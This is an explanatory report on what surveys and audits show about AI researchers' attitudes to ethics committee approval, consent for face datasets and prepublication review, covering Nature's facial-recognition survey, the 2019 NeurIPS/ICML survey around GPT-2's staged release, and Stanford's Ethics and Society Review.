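# What surveys show about researchers' attitudes to ethics approval and review of AI work

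## What kinds of review do these surveys ask about?

In research ethics review, someone other than the researcher judges whether a study, or the release of its results, is acceptable. The best-known form grew out of medicine. In 1979, after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, a US commission published the Belmont Report, which set out principles for research on people. Federal regulations based on those principles then required researchers to get permission from an ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB). Similar processes exist in more than 80 countries, according to Hawkins and Mittelstadt's *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023).

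Computer scientists came late to this system, and a handful of surveys have asked AI researchers what they think of it or its alternatives. In 2020, *Nature* asked 480 facial-recognition researchers about consent and ethics approval. Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine-learning researchers about review before publication in a 2019 survey, and reported the answers in 2021. Both surveys are about "ethics review" in a loose sense, but the reviewing bodies have different powers and look at different things, so a researcher could accept one and resent the other.

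| Kind of review | Who decides | When | On what grounds | Can it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee approval | A committee, usually at the researcher's institution | Before the study starts | Risks to the people under study | Yes |
| Review as a condition of funding | The funder, sometimes on a panel's advice | Before the money arrives | Benefits to society, less often harms | It can withhold the money |
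| Prepublication review | The researcher's own institution | After the work, before release | Consequences of releasing the paper or model | It can stop the release, if the institution grants that power |
| Conference ethics review | The conference's organisers, sometimes with ethics advisers | After the work, at submission | Conduct of the research, sometimes its wider effects | It can stop publication at that conference |

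Researchers apply to an ethics committee by describing their project, its risks to participants and how they propose to reduce those risks. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) explains that a committee's chair and secretariat often handle low-risk applications themselves, while the full committee reviews higher-risk ones, such as those involving deception or vulnerable people.

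Funders have less control, since a researcher turned down by one may find money elsewhere. They also tend to ask about benefits. The US National Science Foundation judges proposals on their "broader impacts" as well as their intellectual merit, but Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues argue in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that applicants have little incentive to volunteer possible harms. They cite a British experiment in which nanoscience applicants had to submit a register of risks. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Stanford University has been stricter with some of its AI grants, withholding the money until researchers complete an ethics review, which Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues describe in *ESR* (2021).

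Prepublication review takes place inside the laboratory or university that did the work. The obvious worry at this stage is dual use, the harmful reuse of research done for a harmless purpose. Zhang and colleagues described prepublication review to their respondents as a serious discussion of the ethics of release, which leaves open whether anyone can block the release.

Conference ethics review usually begins with an ethics flag, a reviewer's formal mark that a paper raises an ethical concern. At the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, the organisers sent 13 papers with ethics flags and strong technical reviews to a pool of ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that the conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic data. Some networking conferences require ethics committee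 approval for research on users but reserve the right to judge the ethics again. One of them, SIGCOMM, received a paper in 2015 that measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. After long debate, the programme committee published it with a note at the top about the controversy. Rejecting the paper would have denied the authors a publication but could not have prevented the data collection, which had already taken place.

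### Why much AI research never reaches an ethics committee

The Common Rule, the US regulation on human-subjects research, defines a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator obtains information. The word "about" excludes many studies. Bernstein and colleagues write that committees such as Stanford's treat a study as outside their remit if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour, and that most AI research is of this kind.

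When committees do review a study, under the federal rules they should also not count among its risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. If a facial-recognition project photographs volunteers, for example, the committee can ask whether they agreed and how the researchers will store the pictures. Bernstein and colleagues point out that an authoritarian state could use even a perfectly unbiased system to track down dissidents, but the committee should not weigh that risk. Someone who worries mainly about surveillance could therefore support ethics approval even though it would not address that worry.

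Paid annotators, who label data or rate a model's answers, are a borderline case of human subjects. The author checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body in language processing, distinguishes the two. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, argues for counting annotators as participants so that they gain protection and oversight. Institutions differ in practice. The annotators in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) rated rewritten policies and benchmark questions, and their work fell below the institution's threshold for review. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), people scored a model's replies to fictional requests for advice, and a departmental ethics committee at Ben-Gurion University approved the study. Both papers reported this in answer to the same question on the NeurIPS author checklist, which defers to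 local rules.

Chinese law now goes beyond human subjects. MLex's *China rolls out first comprehensive AI ethics framework with review rules* (2026) describes trial measures that require companies, healthcare providers, universities and research institutes that study or develop AI to set up a system for ethics compliance. CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development* lists risks to human rights, public safety, health and the environment among those that bring work under the measures. Kerasidou and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, does not directly cover scientific research.

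### How often AI papers report ethics approval

The lowest reported rate of ethics approval comes from natural language processing. In *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021) searched the field's main archive for phrases such as "review board", "ethics committee" and "consent form". They concluded that fewer than 0.8% of papers since 2006 had sought ethics approval, rising to just under 1.3% for papers since 2016. They checked 210 hits by hand and judged that about 94% concerned real approvals, although 29 of the 210 mentioned a consent form but no committee. At CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, about 35% of papers contained such phrases.

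Hawkins and Mittelstadt call the 0.8% unsurprising because it is a share of all papers, including those in which nobody outside the research team took part. Their audit counted only papers that collected data from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Of 143 such papers at NeurIPS between 2018 and 2021, 10% mentioned review by an ethics committee. None did in 2018 or 2019, and 19% did in 2021, the year NeurIPS introduced a checklist with a question about such review. The checklist had a much larger effect on disclosure of pay, with the share of papers reporting what workers earned rising from 12% to 54% in a year.

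McKee used a language model to search the proceedings of two large AI conferences for papers with original data from human participants. Independent ethical review was reported in 53.6% of these papers at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 and 9.9% at AAAI from 2021 to 2023, with a weighted average of 25.8%. The NeurIPS figure is far higher than Hawkins and Mittelstadt's. This is probably partly because McKee included behavioural experiments, which committees plainly cover, while crowdsourcing papers contain a lot of labelling work, which committees may not cover. The studies also used different methods and covered different years, so neither figure can reliably be used to estimate the other.

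Customs vary widely in other parts of computing. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found that all but 17 of 116 computer security papers with human subjects mentioned a review board. In data visualization, *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (Besançon and Isenberg, 2026) found 189 papers with human participants at the 2024 and 2025 meetings of the field's main conference. Only 26 of them (13.8%) reported both informed consent and either ethics approval or an exemption from it.

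A low figure does not necessarily mean that researchers are breaking the rules. The work may be exempt, or the researcher may have no committee to ask. In nine of the security papers, researchers said they wanted review but had no access to it. Authors may also get approval without reporting it. Santy and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that anyone who had gone through the approval process would fail to mention it, but Besançon and Isenberg have direct experience to the contrary. Publishers and institutions investigated some of Besançon's papers over missing approval statements and cleared them, because either no approval procedure had existed or the authors had followed it without reporting it. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks and found that language-processing papers also often omit what annotators earned and how they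 were trained. A paper's failure to mention ethics approval is therefore weak evidence that approval was missing, though it leaves readers unable to check.

### What to look for in a survey of researchers

Surveys record what researchers say they want, whereas the audits record what they write down. The first thing to check in a survey is its response rate, the share of invited people who answered. Those who answer may differ from those who do not, and the resulting error, called non-response bias, does not shrink as the number of answers grows. Suppose a team invites 1,000 researchers, 200 reply, and 140 of those (70%) favour compulsory review. If half of the 800 who did not reply are also in favour, support in the whole group is 54%. If only 30% of them are, it is 38%. We cannot tell from the replies alone which figure is closer to the truth. The direction of the bias is not obvious either,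 since people who care about ethics have a reason to answer such a survey, and so do people who are fed up with paperwork.

A large sample does not solve the problems of opt-in surveys. The rule that 385 answers give a margin of error of five percentage points accounts only for chance variation in a random sample. In an opt-in survey, people respond through an open link, so nobody knows how many saw the invitation, and the response rate can't be calculated.

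*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson et al., 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. Ten did not report where they recruited respondents, and 38 did not report testing their study materials beforehand. Fourteen claimed representative samples, but the papers used the term so inconsistently that the review describes an "illusion of representation". Twenty mentioned neither ethics approval nor informed consent, so survey research on AI has much the same problem as the papers in the audits. Sampling problems may be milder in surveys of AI researchers, who are a narrower group than the public and easier to list, but there is less reason to expect the wording problems to be milder.

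Respondents tend to agree with survey statements, and on sensitive subjects they lean towards answers that others will approve of. Small changes in wording, such as "concern" for "fear", can also shift results. Being in favour of ethics is the respectable answer for a scientist, so a question about whether researchers should think about harm before publishing will probably draw more support than one about whether a committee should be able to stop them, even from the same people.

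Survey questions about ethics review often combine four issues: whether review is good, whether it should be compulsory, who should do it, and whether those people are competent. Prunkl and colleagues report that surveys generally find that ethics committees are seen as useful and necessary, while critics complain of bureaucracy and large differences between committees' verdicts. These views are compatible, since someone can think review is worthwhile and still object to a particular committee, or want advice without wanting anyone to have a veto.

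*Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* (2021) proposes a checklist for responsible use of language data. It encourages researchers to use their institutions' guidance, but warns that some review boards lack the legal and ethical expertise to check whether a project complies with the law. It also recommends that the field's professional body set its own minimum expectations.

Some universities have been working on the problem of expertise. Oxford's central ethics committee began to re-examine its handling of AI research in 2023 and held a workshop with researchers in March 2024. Kerasidou and colleagues report that by December 2025 Oxford was setting up a panel of specialist advisers and a register of AI studies, and was considering training for committee members. Workshop participants thought the existing committees were a good basis for reviewing AI research. They found its wider effects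 on society harder to deal with, and suggested that funders and other bodies might be better placed to judge those.

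## Do facial-recognition researchers think consent and ethics approval are needed?

*Nature* surveyed facial-recognition researchers in 2020, when their field was facing criticism for two practices. Some researchers had published methods for recognising Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, from their faces. Many others had built or used datasets of faces without the consent of the people pictured.

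The news site Coda Story described the Uyghur papers in 2019. China was then holding around a million Uyghurs in "re-education" camps, and Chinese companies were selling software to the police to sort people by ethnicity. A paper at a Chinese biometrics conference in 2016 offered better ways to tell Uyghurs from the Han majority. In 2017, researchers at Xinjiang University described a database of at least 800 Uyghur and Kazakh volunteers.

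The paper that caused the outcry, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, appeared in a Wiley data-mining journal in 2018. The team took more than 7,000 photographs of 300 Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students at Dalian Minzu University and found that T-shaped regions of the face were the best guide to ethnicity. Few people noticed until a PhD student, Os Keyes, tweeted the abstract in May 2019. Coda Story found no evidence that the police or surveillance companies had applied the results, though the team had mentioned border control and public security as uses for face recognition.

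One of the five authors, Wanquan Liu, worked at Curtin University in Australia. In August 2021, after *Nature*'s survey, Curtin concluded that he had obtained neither informed consent nor the ethics approvals it required. "Ethics approval should have been sought by the academic," the university told Needham of Reuters. But according to Wiley's notice on the paper, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), the authors had ethics and consent approval from another university, Dalian Minzu University.

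That approval may have meant little. IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* reports that the approval letter was dated two months after the authors submitted the paper, and that the consent form described the purpose of the research only as non-commercial. Curtin asked Wiley to retract the paper. Wiley removed Curtin's name from it, and *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024) still questioned when the authors had collected the faces. A rule requiring ethics approval for such research could therefore have allowed this study, depending on whose approval counted and how closely the committee examined it.

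The complaint about datasets applies to far more research. In *About Face*, Raji and Fried (2021) examined 133 face datasets from 1976 to 2019, which together hold about 145 million images. Early researchers mostly arranged photo shoots. FERET, a dataset funded by the US government, contains 14,126 images of 1,199 people, taken in 15 sessions between 1993 and 1996. In 2007, Labeled Faces in the Wild instead used more than 13,000 images from the web, and later datasets used pictures from Google, Flickr and YouTube. A few teams used cameras in a café, on a campus or in a public square.

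Deep learning then increased the demand for data. The average dataset had about 11,000 images between 1996 and 2007 and 2.6 million after 2014. Over the same period, the share of datasets collected with consent fell from over 86% to 8.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Datasets behind face biometrics reveal fields' ethical backslide*. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) hoped their audit of a popular image collection would lead to mandatory review boards for anyone assembling large datasets.

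### What the 480 researchers said

In a *Nature* survey, 480 people working in facial recognition, computer vision and AI responded, two-thirds of them in Europe and North America. The figures below come from Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*, which gives some of them only approximately.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Consent from people pictured | 193 of 480 (40%) wanted specific informed consent; others thought it enough to comply with the image's licence |
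| Ethics approval | Just under half said research should need it; about a quarter said it depends on the study |
| Ethics committees | Far fewer were confident that the committees are up to the job |
| Research on vulnerable groups | About a quarter accepted it with consent; 71% said it is or may be unethical |
| Research on sensitive traits, such as sexual identity or ethnicity | About 15% said nobody should do it; over 40% said it should require informed consent |
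| Preventing ethics breaches | A slight majority favoured peer review that covers human-subjects ethics; over 40% favoured peer review of the research's value, and over 40% more diligence and retractions by journals |
| Training in the ethics of facial recognition | More than half wanted more; about a quarter of those had received any |

The disagreement over licences is partly about whose permission matters. The owner of a photograph can let others reuse it under a Creative Commons licence without the knowledge of the person pictured. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues write in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) that many dataset developers mistakenly assume such a licence deals with privacy.

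Getting consent and paying participants is expensive, though, which gives researchers who settle for the licence a practical argument. Xiang and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, built a dataset for which everyone pictured gave informed consent and was paid. They spent an average of $10.75 per image, on top of fixed costs of around $450,000. At that price, the 2.6 million images in an average face dataset from the deep-learning era would cost about $28 million. Consent was still rare when they published, five years after *Nature*'s survey. Of 27 comparable image datasets, only four came with any mention of consent, and seven had been withdrawn by their creators.

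The "just under half" who wanted approval leaves out the people who said it depends on the study. Including them, nearly three-quarters thought that at least some facial-recognition research should need an ethics committee's permission. But those who said it depends may have had very different studies in mind. One might want approval only for new photographs of volunteers, and another only for pictures taken from the web.

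Respondents were most uneasy about research on vulnerable groups. They could choose an answer that accepted such research if the subjects consented, so the 71% who called it unethical or possibly unethical apparently thought consent might not be enough. The Dalian study shows why it might not be. James Leibold, a scholar of ethnicity in China, told Coda Story that the students may not have fully understood how the researchers would use their data or what it could mean for their communities. Even if all 300 had understood and freely agreed, they could not have consented for other Uyghurs whom a camera might later pick out. The 71% figure, however, combines people who were sure with people who only had doubts.

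The most popular remedy is peer review that covers human-subjects ethics. Like conference ethics review, and unlike ethics committee approval, it comes too late to prevent the data collection.

### Why want approval from a committee you don't trust?

More respondents wanted ethics approval than had confidence in the committees, so some must have wanted approval from committees they lacked confidence in. Even so, requiring approval makes researchers set out their plans for someone else to examine, and it gives a university a rule to enforce. Curtin could find that Liu had committed a breach because it had such a rule. These benefits don't require a particularly good committee, though a poor one will miss more problems.

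There are good reasons to doubt that ethics committees can review this work well. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) drew on workshops with 42 people from AI and data science institutions and on eight expert interviews. Committee members are often unpaid volunteers who may lack the time and training to review an AI project properly, and research suggests that many scientists think the committees exist to enforce compliance rather than to make their work safer. Projects that claimed to detect homosexuality or criminality from images passed ethics review. Many guidelines also exempt publicly available data, so a team that gathers a million faces from the web may not have to apply for approval. If *Nature*'s respondents wanted that kind of work to need approval, many committees would first need a wider remit.

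Committee members have similar worries. In *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, a 2026 study of health research committees in Tanzania, the head of one secretariat said that most training covered conventional ethics and clinical trials and that there was little guidance on AI. *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review*, a literature review, also notes that the lawyers, doctors, nurses and laypeople on ethics committees have rarely had formal training in computer or data science. Some of the documents it covers suggest, as a hypothesis, that more expertise would make researchers more willing to undergo review.

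*Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* cites research in which most researchers acknowledged that ethics committees lacked proficiency in AI. Many did not consider this a serious problem, because they thought their own work raised the same ethical issues as other research with big data. That seems reasonable for questions such as how to store photographs securely, but it is less convincing for a system that guesses ethnicity, where the main danger is how someone else might use it.

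### The argument about scientific exchange

Researchers also disagree about how far to restrict science that others may misuse. Biometric Update reports that Anil Jain, a prominent biometrics researcher at Michigan State University, warned in *Nature*'s article against letting bad actions "curtail scientific exchange". Coda Story had named Jain as an adviser to China's largest biometrics conference, held in the capital of Xinjiang in 2018, and as one of three prominent US researchers who travelled there to speak. At the conference, researchers from Xinjiang's police college and university presented a way to find text about "extreme religion" hidden in images, though no papers were about recognising Uyghur faces.

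Jain's warning has some merit, because boycotting a conference or refusing papers from a country also affects scientists who have done nothing wrong, and work on neglected groups can be useful. Wiley made the second point in 2019 when it defended the Dalian paper. It said developers had designed facial recognition mostly with white faces, so research on other people would enrich the field. But this is a weak defence of that paper. As IPVM points out, the authors were trying to recognise ethnicity, and they found that their T-shaped regions were "not suitable for general face recognition".

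Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven who campaigned for the paper's retraction, rejected the idea that technology is neutral and only its users do good or harm. He called that idea "moral disengagement" and wanted to block some types of research from China on vulnerable groups. Karen Levy, a sociologist at Cornell University, told *Nature* that some researchers still think concerns about applications are not relevant to them, but she also saw a "real awakening" among scientists.

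The survey gives some support to Levy's second observation. More than 40% of respondents wanted a ban on real-time mass surveillance with facial recognition, and no further regulation was the least popular option. Respondents were relatively comfortable with the technology being used to check identities at airports and unlock phones, but more troubled by its use in hiring or by companies tracking people in public. Many researchers, then, do care about how people use their work. Ethics approval would not necessarily address their concerns, because US committees are not supposed to count a study's long-range effects on society among its risks.

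### How precise is the 40%?

If the 480 respondents were a random sample of the field, the usual 95% margin of error for the 193 who wanted specific informed consent would be

1.96 × √(0.402 × 0.598 / 480) ≈ 0.044,

or a little over four percentage points either way. The true share would then probably lie between 36% and 45%. The margin for ethics approval is about the same, so "just under half" could easily be a small majority.

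The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula covers only random sampling error. Biometric Update gives no response rate, so we cannot tell how many people ignored the survey or whether they cared less about consent. Geography may matter too. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 45% of researchers in Europe and North America wanted specific consent but only 30% of those elsewhere did. A sample with two-thirds of its members in the first group would show 40%, but if the field were split evenly between the two groups, the true figure would be 37.5%. A larger sample with the same mix of countries would repeat the error. The respondents also included people in computer vision and AI more generally, whose views may differ from those of researchers who work on faces every day.

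Biometric Update does not reproduce the exact questions either, and their wording matters a lot. "Specific informed consent" is a demanding standard, and many of those who thought a licence sufficient might still have agreed that people should be able to have their pictures removed from a dataset.

### A larger survey on permission to use data

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London put a related question to a much larger group. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Random error on a sample of that size is at most about 1.5 percentage points, but few of the people invited took part. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started the survey. Only 5.3% of those invited finished it, and 4.3% were included in the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues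 assume some self-selection, and the survey was only in English.

About one in four respondents thought AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47% thought companies should need explicit permission from the original creator, as did 43% of researchers in industry. In a separate poll of the British public, 37% chose explicit permission, but a quarter answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Excluding the undecided, the public's figure rises to 49%, about the same as for academics.

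The difference between the 47% and *Nature*'s 40% does not show that support for consent has grown, because the questions differ too much. *Nature* asked about people in images used for research, whereas the London team asked about the creators of material used by companies. A photographer could let a company use a picture without the person in it knowing. Another question was closer to *Nature*'s. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 65% of respondents picked the use of personal data without consent from a list of AI's possible harms. But respondents who chose it as a concern do not necessarily support a rule requiring consent, especially one that would apply to their own research.

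Two-thirds of the respondents also thought developers should be responsible for the effects of their AI systems once in use. But O'Donovan and colleagues report no question about whether AI research should need ethics approval. None of the 13 findings listed for the team's longer report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), concerns ethics review.

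## Do machine-learning researchers want work reviewed before it is published?

Most respondents to the best-known survey on the question want work reviewed before publication, although the kind of review they endorsed was mild. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. The team emailed 3,030 researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent had a one-in-ten chance of winning a $250 gift card.

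### The argument over GPT-2

The survey went out during a dispute about what AI researchers should release. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released a medium-sized version in May, a larger one in August and the full model in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). It was still withholding the full model when Zhang and colleagues' respondents answered the survey.

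OpenAI used the delay to look for misuse. Its staff watched public forums and found some people discussing harmful uses, but hardly anyone with the skills or plans to carry them out. They acknowledged that they could not easily observe states and sophisticated criminals. OpenAI also gave four research organisations early access to study the risks. Its standard agreement required a partner to submit any manuscript for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and let OpenAI refuse permission to publish on safety grounds.

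OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had drawbacks. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises a case study by Newman, who pointed out that outsiders find it harder to evaluate a model they can't fully use. She also mentioned a doctor at Imperial College London who took only 24 hours to adapt GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts, and could have done so earlier if OpenAI had released the whole model at once.

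One organisation's caution also achieves little if another publishes the same thing. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. In September 2019, as the survey began, *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019) argued that the social norms among the makers of such models made self-regulation inadequate.

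### What the respondents agreed to

Zhang and colleagues first defined prepublication review as "a strong norm or policy" of discussing the ethics of publication when work has some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour and be able to affect real decisions, such as whether to leave out part of the research. Respondents then said how far they agreed that machine-learning research institutions, including firms, governments and universities, should practise such review, taking into account drawbacks such as the demands on researchers' time.

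This definition does not require review by an outside committee or anyone else besides the authors. It also leaves open who decides that work might do harm, so a team that sees no danger in its paper might never hold the discussion. OpenAI's agreement with its partners went much further, because it gave someone else a veto. Still, the definition requires more than good intentions, and the reminder about drawbacks gave sceptics a reason to say no.

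The paper records 373 answers to this question:

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 76 | 20% |
| Somewhat agree | 147 | 39% |
| Somewhat disagree | 72 | 19% |
| Strongly disagree | 54 | 14% |
| Don't know | 24 | 6% |

Of the 373 respondents, 223 (60%) were in favour. The paper gives 59%, apparently because it adds two rounded percentages. Excluding people who didn't know, support rises to 64% (223 of 349). Sampling error alone gives these figures a margin of about five percentage points either way.

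Many of these opinions were mild. Of the 349 people who took a side, 219 chose one of the two "somewhat" answers, and the question had no neutral option. Zhang and colleagues did offer one when they asked in the same survey about Google's decision not to renew a Pentagon contract, and about 23% neither supported nor opposed the decision. If the same share had been neutral about prepublication review, and had all come from the two "somewhat" groups in proportion to their size, support would have been about 45% and opposition 26%. Supporters would still have outnumbered opponents, but they would no longer have been a majority.

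The figure is higher than the "just under half" of *Nature*'s respondents who wanted ethics approval for facial-recognition research, but it concerns a much milder form of review.

Support for review was stronger among people who were familiar with AI safety research and among those who wanted it to have a higher priority. Zhang and colleagues defined the field broadly, as work to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Most respondents (68%) wanted it to have a higher priority. The link with support for review was modest, and it does not show that learning about safety changes anyone's mind, because people who already worry about harm may be more likely to read about safety.

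### Does support for review conflict with support for openness?

The same respondents strongly favoured sharing research. Each saw three items from a list of seven and chose one of six answers for each, from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". The table gives the two strictest answers for six of the items.

| Part of the research | Must always be shared | Needs a very strong reason not to share |
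|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 84% | 11% |
| Results | 74% | 19% |
| Detailed description of methods | 66% | 21% |
| Code | 27% | 31% |
| Trained model | 22% | 31% |
| Training data | 16% | 40% |

If 60% support review and 84% think researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, at least 44% hold both views. The two are compatible for most research. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 but withheld the larger models, and only 22% of respondents thought researchers must always share their models. Those who wanted "a very strong reason" for keeping a model private could also support review as a way to decide whether there is one.

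The views conflict when the description is dangerous. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of research on drug-discovery models, which others could misuse to design biochemical weapons. Reviewers might reasonably conclude that the researchers should not explain their method, even in outline. Someone who believes that researchers must always share such descriptions would have to reject that conclusion or make an exception. Zhang and colleagues did not ask respondents which they would do.

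Zhang and colleagues found that respondents who knew more about AI safety or gave it a higher priority were more likely to support review, but they found no significant link between either factor and how openly respondents wanted to share research. Where respondents took their first degree seems to have mattered more to openness. On a scale from 0 to 5, those who studied in Asia rated the sharing of trained models 4.04 on average, compared with 3.16 for those who studied in North America, though these groups contained only 45 and 34 people.

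Participants in a 2026 study, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, also treated openness as a matter of degree, with different implications for data, models and software. Some wanted laws to force companies to open their models, or at least to make them available for research and accountability. Others wanted limits where full openness could do harm. If a law required every model to be open, a reviewer could no longer recommend withholding one.

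### Could non-response explain the majority?

To check for non-response bias, Zhang and colleagues looked up public information about a random sample of 446 people who had not answered and compared them with those who had. The two groups were similar in gender and region, but 80% of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68% of non-respondents. Respondents were also more likely to be PhD students and had a lower average h-index (14 versus 20), a measure of how much researchers publish and how often others cite them. The team saw no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias".

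Academics are overrepresented, but not by enough to matter much. If they were 20 points more favourable to review than everyone else, correcting the imbalance would lower support by only 2.4 points (0.12 × 20). The gap would have to exceed 80 points to bring support down from 60% to below half, which is implausible.

But the comparison covers only careers, not opinions. Of the 3,030 people invited, 2,657 didn't answer the question about review. If fewer than 49% of those 2,657 were in favour, about 11 percentage points below the share among people who answered, supporters would be a minority of everyone invited.

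The difference could be smaller than that. The survey also covered forecasts of AI progress and the countries where people wanted to work, and these topics and the gift cards should have attracted some researchers with little interest in ethics. But researchers with a high h-index were less likely to respond, and these are often the senior authors who would have to attend the meetings.

The sample also leaves out much of the field. Product-focused researchers in companies publish less at these conferences, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their respondents may lean towards theory. Theorists may rarely write papers with any obvious chance of adverse impact, in which case they could support review without expecting it to create much extra work for them.

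### Why did 98% of experts agree in 2023?

Schuett and colleagues found far stronger support in a survey in April and May 2023. They asked 92 experts on AI safety and governance what "AGI labs" should do, and 51 replied. The term refers to companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build AI as capable as humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When asked whether these labs should review potential harms internally before publishing research, 38 respondents strongly agreed, 12 somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed.

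The sample explains part of the gap. Schuett and colleagues picked people for their expertise in safety and governance, and acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew. About half of the respondents worked at the labs in question. The 33 who agreed to be named included Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2019 survey, and Irene Solaiman, who led the report on GPT-2's release.

Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much a sample like this might affect the average. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), average support in their analysis was 0.4. For someone with the highest familiarity with AI safety who wanted it to have much higher priority, their regression implies support of roughly 0.9. The experts in 2023 averaged 1.69, so those two factors leave much of the difference unexplained.

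The wording probably explains some of the difference between the 2019 and 2023 results. The 2023 statement did not mention costs, a minimum length for the review or what the review could change. It also applied only to a few companies building very powerful systems. A university researcher can easily agree that OpenAI should check its papers for danger, but the 2019 question covered all research institutions, including the respondent's own.

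Schuett and colleagues' respondents rated 50 proposals, and on average 85% agreed with each one. The team suspects that abstract phrasing pushed agreement up. One proposal with clearer consequences was that labs should not release powerful models openly unless they can show that doing so is safe enough. It drew agreement from 84% and disagreement from seven of the 51 respondents. The lack of a neutral option in the 2019 survey can't explain the gap, however, because Schuett and colleagues' respondents had one and none of them used it on internal review.

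Opinions may also have changed in the four years between the surveys, as language models went from research projects to products with millions of users. The two results cannot show whether they did, because the surveys asked different people a different question. This problem is common in research on public attitudes, where only one of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed reported several rounds of the same survey.

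### Harmful systems and government regulation

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of language-processing researchers, comes closer to addressing whether release itself can be wrong. It covers 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of those who qualified. The team recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and a conference, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. Americans were heavily overrepresented.

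Among respondents who took a side, 59% agreed that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. Women were much more likely to agree than men (74% against 53%). At these rates, about 55% would have agreed if the sample had been 91% male, like Zhang and colleagues' respondents.

The statement is vague, as Michael and colleagues admit, because much depends on how easily people can misuse the system and how its makers release it. It is also about whether release is ethical, rather than whether work should be reviewed first. A researcher might think it unethical to release a dangerous system but see no need for a review to establish that, while another might think release acceptable as long as a review has taken place. The match with the 59% that Zhang and colleagues published is therefore a coincidence and does not confirm their finding.

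Fewer respondents, 41%, agreed that governments should regulate the development and deployment of language-processing systems. Michael and colleagues intended the statement to cover any regulation at all, but respondents interpreted it in different ways. Some said their answer depended on the use, or on whether general laws, such as those on data privacy, counted. Even so, some respondents must have thought it wrong to release easily misused systems but did not agree that governments should regulate the field.

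Zhang and colleagues' respondents were also wary of governments. They rated how much they trusted various bodies to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. The government of the country where they worked averaged 1.33, while non-governmental scientific organisations scored above 2. Researchers might therefore accept review by a scientific association more readily than review by a ministry, but the question was about AI in general, and they were not asked whom they would trust to review their own papers.

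## What do researchers say once they have been through review?

The fullest evidence on how burdensome researchers found a review, and whether it changed their work, comes from the Ethics and Society Review, which Stanford requires before it releases certain AI grants. A group of professors and staff set it up in 2020 to cover risks to society that ethics committees mostly leave out.

Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the process, say that applicants submit a statement of a page or more with their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and then explain how their research design will reduce those risks. The designers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a problem and then argue that it was unlikely. The funder judges the proposals on merit and passes on the ones it wants to support. At least two professors,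 including one from the proposal's broad field, read each of these and score their level of concern from 1 to 5. The panel, which has included anthropologists, philosophers and computer scientists, then meets to discuss the most worrying cases. All applicants receive written comments, and some have to reply, occasionally more than once, before the panel makes its recommendation to the funder, which makes the final decision.

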